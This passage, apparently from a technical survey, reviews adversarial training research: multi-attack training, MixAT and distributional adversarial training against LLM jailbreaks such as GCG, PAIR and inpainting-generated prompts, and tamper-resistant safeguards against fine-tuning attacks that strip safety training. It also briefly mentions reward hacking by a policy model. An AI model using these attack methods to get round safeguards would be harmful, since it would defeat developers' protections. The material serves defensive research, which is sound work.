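| The weights are secret, but outsiders can send many queries and also use surrogates | Use adversarial training, and measure both risks separately | Moderate for images. Zimmer and Karame found that it beat tuned settings against both attacks |
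| Realistic changes have to keep a program or file working, and gradient searches change different features | Train on a search that alters real objects, even if it is slow and yields fewer examples | Moderate for malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues and the AutoRobust study agree, but both changed more than access |
| Realistic attacks are slow, but a small sample shows that gradient attacks change the same features | Train on the cheap gradient attacks and test with the realistic ones | Weak. The support comes from botnet detection and from one test attack |
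| The model is an agent with opponents, and the developer wants to find its failures | Let the simulated attacker see the agent's internal state | Good for one football game, weaker for a small language model |
| The model is an agent, and the developer wants to train it on attacks | Start with query-only attackers, which are simpler to set up | Weak. Casper and colleagues found no clear gain from more access, but did not test against new attackers |
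| Adversarial training is too expensive | Tune the training settings against the more likely attack, or search for a compromise | Moderate for the conflict between the two attacks, but the protection is lower than from adversarial training |

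## Combining several simulated attackers

The payments company can run several simulated attackers against the same detector and train it on the attacks they find, but then it has to decide how much weight to give each attacker.

### Worst, average or random

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two strategies for image classifiers. If $A_k(x)$ is the altered version of input $x$ that attacker $k$ finds, and there are $n$ attackers, the strategies are

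$$\text{max:}\;\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k L(A_k(x), y; \theta)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{avg:}\;\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(A_k(x), y; \theta)\Big]$$

The "max" strategy trains the model against an attacker who can choose the most damaging attack for each input, while "avg" lowers the average loss across the attacks. Both run every attack on every input, so the computation grows in proportion to $n$. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces the computation by drawing one attack at random for each batch. Over many batches this lowers the same average loss as "avg", although each update is noisier.

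The linear fraud detector from earlier has weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and it gives a fraudulent payment a score of 0.3. One simulated fraudster can change each input by up to 0.1 (an $L_\infty$ limit), which lowers the score to −0.05. A second can make changes that add up to 0.2 (an $L_1$ limit), and lowers the score to −0.1 by applying the full 0.2 to the first input. The losses are 0.718 and 0.744, so "max" trains only on the second fraudster's payment. "Avg" trains on both, and a random draw trains on one or the other. The worst attack can change during training. If the weights became 1.5, −1 and 1, the first fraudster would still lower the score by 0.35, but the second would lower it by only 0.3.

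### When resisting one attack means failing another

No model can resist certain pairs of attacks at the same time. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple classification problem with one strong feature that usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features that are mostly noise but each correlate very slightly with the label.

Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right about 98% of the time. An $L_\infty$ attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 can change each average from 0.02 to −0.02 times the label, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 2%, but can barely affect the strong feature. An $L_1$ attacker with a total change of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can hardly affect the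 sum of the weak ones, which is typically around 200.

A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist the first attacker and on the weak features to resist the second. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, the same error it would get by always giving the same answer. They prove a similar but slightly weaker result for $L_\infty$ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts of an image. Real images are much more complicated than this problem, so the proof doesn't show that the same conflict exists for them.

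### Results on images

In experiments, Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict. On handwritten digits, they trained separate networks on $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks, which classified 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% of images correctly, respectively, against the attacks they were trained on. Without a conflict, one network could reach up to 71.8% against an attacker who chooses among all three. The network trained with "max" reached 52.4%, and the one trained with "avg" reached 49.9%. On the small photographs of CIFAR10, with $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks, the upper limit was 66.2%, and the networks reached 61.1% with "max" and 59.4% with "avg". Networks trained on a single attack did worse, reaching at most 6.8% on digits and 53.1% on photographs.

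Part of the shortfall on digits came from gradient masking. Networks trained on $L_\infty$ attacks learned filters that ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. Most of each image is black, and an $L_\infty$ attacker can't brighten a black pixel enough to activate these filters. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacker can activate them by changing a few pixels a lot, but a gradient search misses these changes because the gradient at a black pixel is zero. Networks trained on all three attacks learned the same filters. They appeared to resist the gradient searches used in training, but failed against searches that used only the network's predictions. Kurakin and colleagues' earlier problem came from single-step attacks, but here the training attacks took many steps. Tramèr and Boneh suggest adding gradient-free attacks to training, although this would require a lot of computation.

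Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, changed the search itself. "Max" runs a separate search for each limit and compares the results only at the end. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), compares them at every step:

1. Starting from the current altered image, take one step suited to each of the three limits.
2. Move each of the three results back within its own limit.
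3. Compute the loss on each one, and continue from the one with the highest loss.

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. Under "all attacks", an image counts only if the network withstood every attack.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_1$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, max | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Digits, avg | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
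| Digits, MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR10, max | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR10, avg | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR10, MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

"Max" did better than "avg" on digits but worse on CIFAR10, even though only "max" is designed to optimize the figure in the last column. With an imperfect search, the attack that looks worst during training may not be the worst, so a developer can't assume that the formula designed for that figure gives the best result.

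"Max" and "avg" were also harder to tune than MSD. On digits, only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for "max" gave more than 40% accuracy against all attacks, while about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%. "Avg" gave reasonable results only when they trained it with a larger $L_1$ limit than the one in the test. Nearly all the networks scored above 50% against gradient-based attacks, and one gradient-free attack caused most of the drop in accuracy.

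The size of MSD's advantage depends on the comparison. Maini and colleagues also compared it with the results that Tramèr and Boneh had reported for their own networks, using a less thorough test. In that comparison, MSD was ahead of "max" by 12.8 points on digits but by only 2.1 on CIFAR10, where the test had two kinds of attack instead of three.

The random draw has less support. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that it was the only feasible way to combine attacks on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. It did much worse there than training on a single attack with one broad limit on how different the altered image could look, according to a learned measure of visual similarity.

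All of these attacks except some of the gradient-free searches were in the training set. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021) tested networks on other kinds of change, which were not limited by the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ or $L_1$ norm. Networks trained by two methods that use several of these limits, one of them "max", withstood every unseen attack on almost twice as many images as the best network without such training. The paper concludes that robustness generalises "to some extent" beyond the attacks used in training.

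### Attackers who mix their methods

An attacker can also apply two kinds of change to the same input, each at part of its full strength. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, against a linear classifier, mixing changes under limits such as $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ in this way is no more effective than using the better of the two alone. In the fraud detector example, the first fraudster lowers the score by 0.175 at half strength and the second lowers it by 0.2. The total of 0.375 is less than the 0.4 that the second fraudster achieves alone at full strength.

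Mixing pixel changes with rotations and shifts was more damaging. Networks trained with "max" on both kinds of change classified 83.8% of digits correctly when the attacker had to choose one kind, but only 62.6% when the attacker could mix the two. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. For the payments company, a detector that resists altered amounts and split payments separately may still fail when a fraudster does a little of each.

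### MixAT: changing the words and the embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which changes a prompt's embeddings but not its words, gave limited protection against attacks that reword the request. *MIXAT* (2025) trains language models on both kinds of change at once:

1. For half of the training batches, chosen at random, another language model rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. This rewording attack is called PAP. The other batches keep the plain requests.
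2. The simulated attacker then searches for a small change to the embeddings, and the outer step updates the model, both as in CAT.

If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings of request $x$ and $\mathcal{B}(0, \epsilon)$ contains the embedding changes of length up to $\epsilon$, the perturbation set is

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \delta \in \mathcal{B}(0, \epsilon) \,\}$$

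A simpler version, DualAT, trains on rewordings in some batches and embedding changes in others, but never combines the two. The table compares them on Llama-3-8B. All columns except the last give ASRs in per cent. TAP and PAIR rewrite the prompt, and GCG adds a suffix. The best-of-all ASR also covers plain requests, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks.

| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Best-of-all | Harmless requests answered |
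|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 30 | 47.5 | 70 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Latent, public version | 22.5 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 63.6 |
| Rewordings only | 2.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70 | 84.4 |
| DualAT | 10 | 7.5 | 25 | 20 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| MixAT | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 47.6 |

Training on rewordings alone left the model vulnerable to GCG, and training on embeddings alone left it vulnerable to TAP and PAIR. MixAT's training included PAP, so its zero in the PAP column doesn't show that robustness transfers to unseen attacks. MixAT wasn't trained on TAP or PAIR, but both resemble PAP because they also reword requests. Against GCG, the attack least like a rewording, MixAT did no better than DualAT and worse than CAT.

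The last column comes from a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal over-refusal. MixAT's Llama-3-8B refused most of them. The public latent version, which its developers trained separately, answered more of them but resisted fewer of the attacks. On Zephyr-7B, MixAT resisted attacks better than CAT and also answered more of the harmless requests, 74% compared with about 50%.

The attack results come from 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The gap between 25% and 15% in the best-of-all column is only four requests. The gap between MixAT and CAT is too large to be due to chance, and it was similar on Qwen2.5-32B, where the best-of-all ASR was 7.5% with MixAT and 82.5% with CAT.

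When *MIXAT* used only attacks generated against the original Llama-3-8B, instead of generating new ones during training, the best-of-all ASR rose from 25% to 52.5%. Using too small a share of reworded requests weakened the model against PAP, while using too large a share weakened it against plain harmful requests, which then rarely appeared in training.

Training Llama-3-8B with MixAT took 1 hour 40 minutes on one graphics processor and cost about $8. Using GCG for 10% of the training attacks raised this to almost 13 hours and $64, even though each GCG search had only a fifth as many steps as in the test. On the same three processors, a full MixAT run cost $22 and a full CAT run $32, because MixAT ran for 300 training steps and CAT for 760. Each step took longer with MixAT, about 58 seconds compared with about 34 for CAT.

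A developer can still adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training, because MixAT trains a small set of extra weights that are added to the original ones. On Zephyr-7B, scaling the extra weights to between half and full strength kept the model fairly robust with little loss of usefulness. Scaling them above full strength made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

### Distributional adversarial training

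Models that resist elaborate attacks sometimes answer a harmful request when a user puts it in the past tense or translates it into another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to training on a small, fixed set of prompts. The inner step searches thoroughly around each prompt, but the set leaves out most of the ways people might ask.

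They distinguish two kinds of harmful prompt. A model-specific prompt exploits the quirks of one model and rarely works on others, as with most GCG suffixes. A data-specific prompt is one that would naturally come before a harmful answer in training text. Such a prompt tends to work on many models because they learn from much of the same text.

Hu and colleagues find data-specific prompts by starting from the harmful answer and working backwards. Most language models write from left to right, so they can't easily produce a prompt from its answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a document, so the developer can give it the answer and have it fill in prompts that could have led there. This technique is called inpainting. Hu and colleagues found that these prompts were more varied than those from GCG or from random changes to the text, and transferred better to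 other models.

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), has four steps:

1. For each of about 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, generate 1,000 prompts by inpainting.
2. Try each prompt on the model to be trained, have a judge model score the answers, and keep the 16 most effective prompts.
3. For each of these prompts, search for the embedding change that most favours the harmful answer over a refusal. The size of the change has no practical limit, but the search stops after 20 or 40 steps.
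4. Update the model to favour the refusal, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary conversations.

In the notation used earlier for CAT, with $\hat{y}$ for the harmful answer and $y$ for the refusal, DAT solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^{\text{diff}}(x \mid \hat{y})} \Big[\max_{\delta}\, \big(\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

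where $p^{\text{diff}}(x \mid \hat{y})$ is the probability that the diffusion model writes prompt $x$ for answer $\hat{y}$, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty for drifting.

### The bound and its assumption

Hu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to use the diffusion model. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the prompts that really lead to harmful answers, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the average over the diffusion model's prompts. Then

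$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

$M$ is the largest absolute value the loss can take, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the average total variation distance between the real prompts and the generated ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of prompts. Because the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from some prompts to others can change the average loss by at most $2M\varepsilon$.

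Suppose a certain answer comes from only three prompts: a plain one 60% of the time, a past-tense one 30% and a translation 10%. If the diffusion model generates them 60%, 35% and 5% of the time, the distance is 0.05, and with $M = 10$ the two average losses differ by at most 1. If the training set contains only the plain prompt, the distance is 0.4 and the losses differ by at most 8.

The bound's usefulness depends mainly on the assumption that $\varepsilon$ is small. A developer can't measure $\varepsilon$ because nobody knows the real distribution of harmful prompts, and the bound is almost uninformative if the generated prompts miss most of the real ones. The bound also applies to the diffusion model's full output, whereas training uses the 16 most effective prompts out of every 1,000. $M$ exists only if the developer caps the loss, and Hu and colleagues removed CAT's loss thresholds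 because this improved robustness. The bound also concerns an average over typical prompts, but a real attacker can look for an unusual one that works.

### Reading the results for Llama-3-8B

Hu and colleagues trained on requests from one collection and tested on 100 from another. The table gives ASRs in per cent. The random-changes attack tries 1,000 scrambled or altered versions of each request, and the repeated-request attack submits the plain request 1,000 times. The averages are calculated from the five separate ASRs.

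| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Repeated request | Inpainting | Average | Best-of-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 59.8 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 21.0 | 88 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 23.8 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 17.4 | 77 |
| Inpainting prompts, no embedding attack | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 29.6 | 88 |
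| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 10.0 | 36 |

CAT's average ASR of 21% understates its vulnerability, because an attacker who can try every attack succeeds on 88% of requests (the best-of-all ASR). Inpainting accounts for nearly all of those successes. DAT lowers the average ASR to 10% and the best-of-all ASR to 36%, while answering the same share of harmless requests as CAT, 46.4%.

However, DAT's training prompts come from the same kind of generator as the inpainting attack, so its result against inpainting shows that it generalises to new requests, not to a new attack method. For CAT, latent training and MixAT, inpainting is a held-out attack. The best-of-all column therefore compares a model that has trained on the strongest attack with models that haven't.

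Without inpainting, the average ASR over the other four attacks is 4.5% for DAT, 4.25% for CAT and 2.5% for MixAT with GCG. The table doesn't show which requests each attack broke, so the best-of-all ASR over these four can only be narrowed to 8–18% for DAT, 13–17% for CAT and 4–10% for MixAT with GCG. On this evidence, DAT doesn't clearly beat the alternatives, although GCG isn't a held-out attack for the MixAT model.

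Training on DAT's inpainting prompts without its embedding attacks cut the inpainting attack's success rate from 98% to 23%, but the random-changes attack still succeeded 88% of the time. Adding the embedding attacks reduced the random-changes rate to zero. Each part of DAT mainly protected against attacks that the other missed, which is a good reason to combine them, but the inpainting prompts helped mostly against attacks from the generator that produced them.

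Hu and colleagues' other tests of the prompts have the same limitation. Using 16 prompts per behaviour instead of one lowered the ASR from 54% to 22%, but the attack was again inpainting. Their main results don't include past-tense or translated requests, although failures on such requests motivated the method. The best sign of transfer is on Qwen2.5-14B, where PAIR's ASR was 14% with CAT and zero with DAT, but MixAT with GCG had already reduced it to 2%. A stronger test would use harmful prompts written by people or produced by a generator unrelated to the diffusion model.

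### Models that score text

It is easier to tell whether an attack has worked when the model outputs a score instead of an answer. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies three kinds of scoring model. Retrievers find passages that match a search query, rerankers order those passages, and reward models rate a language model's answers during its training. An attack succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant passage comes first.

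Tamber and colleagues trained models against four kinds of attack. Simple edits swap, delete or duplicate letters and words. HotFlip uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. PGD changes the embeddings, and injection inserts an unrelated sentence or the search query itself. For every kind except PGD, training adds a penalty when the altered text $x'$ scores higher than it should. For simple edits, HotFlip and sentence injection, the penalty is

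$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the model's score, $x$ is the original text and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. The combined method applies PGD to every text and also draws one of the other three attacks at random for each text, to save computation.

The table shows the results for rerankers. The first three columns of figures give the average number of editing steps an attack needed, up to a limit of 512, and higher is better. No training method used the third attack, in which another language model suggests natural-looking word replacements. The last column gives the ASR of sentence injection as a percentage.

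| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Natural replacements | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1 |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1 |
| Injection | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2 |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3 |

Training on one attack that edits existing text also protected against the others, even though HotFlip needs the model's weights and simple edits need only its scores. For retrievers, training on simple edits protected slightly better against HotFlip than training on HotFlip did. But training on editing attacks didn't help much against injection, and training on injection made rerankers slightly easier to attack by editing. Transfer depended more on what an attack did to the text than on the access it needed, similar to the pattern in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware tests.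 Reward models were a partial exception, since training on injection also made them harder to attack by editing.

The combined reranker was strong against every attack it had trained on, and its accuracy on ordinary searches rose slightly. Combining attacks gave it almost no extra protection against natural replacements, the one attack outside its training, which needed 116 steps to succeed, compared with 115 after training on simple edits alone. The gains against natural replacements were somewhat larger for retrievers (44 steps compared with 39) and reward models (83 compared with 76). With up to 512 steps, natural replacements still succeeded more than 90% of the time against all three kinds of combined model.

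Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models against an attacker that learns, a language model trained to earn high scores from them. Such a model may find answers that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. It writes whole answers, so it isn't limited to the small edits and insertions used in adversarial training. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, and asked another language model to judge the results. With the lighter of two penalties for drifting from the original model, the judge preferred the model trained with the combined reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.6%. With the heavier penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The differences are small but statistically significant. A more strongly trained reward model gave similar results, although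 it predicted preferences on unaltered text less accurately than the ordinary one, so better accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

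## Preparing for an attacker who can change the weights

Retraining a leaked copy of the fraud detector to approve every payment would achieve nothing, because the payments company would still be running the original. An attacker who targets a language model often wants its answers, which an altered copy can provide. The attacker may have stolen the weights, or the model may be open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Either way, the attacker doesn't have to search for a prompt that gets past the model's safety training, because fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples) can remove the safety training.

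Developers have few other defences against an attacker who can change the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that they can't control access to weights that anyone can download, or filter the inputs and outputs of a copy on someone else's computer. It also found no evidence in public documents that the makers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing how dangerous their models become without safeguards.

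### Simulating a fine-tuning attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) adapted adversarial training to this attacker in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input. They assume the attacker has limited computing power, enough for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker with much more computing power might as well train a new model without safeguards.

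Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used TAR to keep a model from answering questions about hazardous topics, such as biological weapons. The procedure is:

1. Train the model to scramble its activations on text about the topic. The model then does badly on questions about it, but fine-tuning can easily undo this.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on text about the topic for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
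3. At several points during this attack, measure how well the copy resists recovering the knowledge.
4. Update the original weights so that the attack would recover less, while preserving the model's other abilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a new simulated attack each time, for 750 rounds.

In symbols, TAR solves

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

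Here $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks. The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attack has worked. $L_{\text{retain}}$ rises when the model gets worse at ordinary text or when its activations on that text drift from their earlier values. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

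The min-max formula for ordinary adversarial training uses the worst allowed change, but this one averages over attacks the developer chose. Even a perfect solution to it would therefore not guarantee anything about attacks outside that set.

Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the result of a 64-step attack takes too much computation, so in step 4 TAR treats the attack as adding a fixed amount to each weight. Suppose an attack lowers one weight from 1.0 to 0.4, and the loss at that point would fall if the weight were 0.1 higher. The developer then raises the original weight to 1.1. This approximation ignores the possibility that an attack starting from 1.1 would change the weight by a different amount.

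The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ also matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's own training loss as high as possible, it rose sharply in the first few steps but was low again later in the attack. They had more success training the attacked copies to have high entropy, which kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If there were only four possible tokens, entropy would be 1.39 when all four were equally likely, but 0.17 when one had a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

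### The first results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of related expert knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The table shows percentages of correct answers, and the figures after attacks are averages.

| Topic | Hazardous questions, no defence | Best other defence, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, TAR |
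|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The other defences lost most of their effect under attack, while TAR kept the model's accuracy close to random guessing on two of the three topics. TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects by about 11 points. Longer simulated attacks in training made the protection last longer, so a developer could increase resistance by using more computation.

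TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama model. The TAR model also scored lower for conversation, with 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

Tamirisa and colleagues added some of the 26 attacks during development, after finding that they broke earlier versions of TAR, so the attacks were not a properly reserved test set. One two-stage attack raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 58.7%. After they included a short version of it in training, the full-length attack reached only 29.7%. This shows that TAR can repair a known weakness, but it gives little evidence of how TAR would perform against attacks that the developer hasn't found.

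### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the biosecurity model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The first release of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues took three of those attacks, which had reportedly failed or only partly succeeded, and ran each five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time. The best run of each attack raised accuracy on the hazardous questions above 60%, not far below the undefended model's 70%.

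Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues slightly changed the training settings or used a standard fine-tuning program instead of the one written for TAR. Attacking the first public version of the model didn't even require fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on the hazardous questions in their usual format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put them in the model's chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed this problem but responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

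An attacker who has the weights can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so Qi and colleagues object to reporting an average over 28 attacks. They also note that 20 of the 28 used the same method on the same text with different settings. Most of the original test measured transfer within one family of attacks, and the new runs show that robustness was unreliable even within that family.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a software fault had weakened their test. It stopped the program from shuffling the examples differently, so the test attacks presented the text in orders the model had already seen in training. They also found hazardous material in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, which explained the weakness to the chat format. After correcting both problems, they reported consistent resistance for 500 steps and variable results at 1,000. The table's figures come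 from this corrected version.

TAR seems to have worked partly by disrupting the attacker's training, an effect that resembles gradient masking. Qi and colleagues saw the loss jump in the first few steps of the failed attacks. When they avoided this jump, most of the protection disappeared.

Fine-tuning on text that left out the restricted topic also restored most of the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions. Such text couldn't have taught it the answers, so the knowledge was still in the model. Qi and colleagues found the same with RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to turn its activations on harmful requests into noise. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back many of the harmful answers.

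### Wider tests in 2026

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama-3-8B defended with TAR and with latent adversarial training. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability, since a harmful answer from a ruined model may be useless.

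All 21 models had at least one serious weakness. Each scored above 0.74 in at least one test, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. These tests measured refusals, for which TAR's gains had been small, so they don't directly contradict its results on hazardous knowledge.

*TamperTest*, another 2026 framework, monitors a model throughout fine-tuning instead of testing it only before and after. This would show whether a safeguard fails in the first few steps or after several hundred, which can be unclear from a single final score.

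A model that resists fine-tuning may not resist other kinds of attack. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that attacks requiring few resources and no fine-tuning could still get harmful answers from models defended with TAR or a similar method, and that adding one of these attacks to training helped only partly. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the related argument that a test covering only fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

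### Using weight changes to test for weaker attacks

A developer who keeps its weights secret may still learn something by attacking them. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether such tests predict how well a model withstands attacks through its prompts. They took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, trained by various methods to do badly on hazardous biology questions, and ran two kinds of attack on them. Five were input attacks that none of the defences had trained on, and six were tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or activations.

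The table shows percentage accuracy on the biology questions for some of the methods. Circuit breaking trains the model to redirect its activations on hazardous text, and RMU pushes them towards random noise. The last column gives a conversation score out of 10.

| Defence | Before attacks | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
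| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues found that on 64 of 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. They also used a private input attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of the team could not see this attack, and fine-tuning did at least as well as it did on 60 of the 65 models. A developer can therefore use a fine-tuning attack's result as a cautious estimate of what an unknown input attack might achieve.

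The success rate of fine-tuning attacks can greatly overestimate that of input attacks. Against circuit breaking, fine-tuning reached 66%, while the best input attack reached 28%. A developer who relied on the fine-tuning estimate would reject nearly every defence in the study, including some that might be good enough for a model offered only through a chat service.

Milder tampering, such as changing the activations or fine-tuning on harmless text, was more useful for predicting which models would do worse under input attacks. Che and colleagues also predicted each model's worst result under input attacks from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between the predicted and actual worst results was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering.

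Fine-tuning is also a search that can fail, so it may not find the worst case. The 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because 64 of them are snapshots from eight training methods and all started from the same Llama model. A developer who uses only a few standard settings could also get an estimate that is too low if a defence disrupts fine-tuning. The TAR model, for example, resisted eight of nine fine-tuning attacks in this study, but it also struggled to write fluent text.

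The fine-tuning attacks on the other defences all used 16 steps or fewer, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. This quick recovery suggests that these methods, like TAR, had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid having to hide knowledge by never teaching it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. This approach needs no simulated attacker, but the developer has to decide before training starts which knowledge to exclude.

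Their filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of specialised words. This stage takes little computation and cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small language model then classifies the flagged documents to determine which to remove. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

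O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, then fine-tuned them on papers about the topics the filter had excluded. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this text, over ten times as much as models with circuit breaking alone. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't bring back the hazardous knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. They found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

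These figures can't be compared directly with TAR's 500 steps. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive, hard to get working and damaging to other abilities. Their models also started out weaker, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the biology questions. They tested only one area of knowledge, so the results don't show how well filtering would prevent behaviour such as writing insults, which a model can learn from many ordinary texts.

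Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered the hazardous questions well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this and improved resistance to some other attacks, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They note that an attacker who already has the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. They also tried training on deliberately false biology documents, but this didn't clearly improve on filtering and often increased the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

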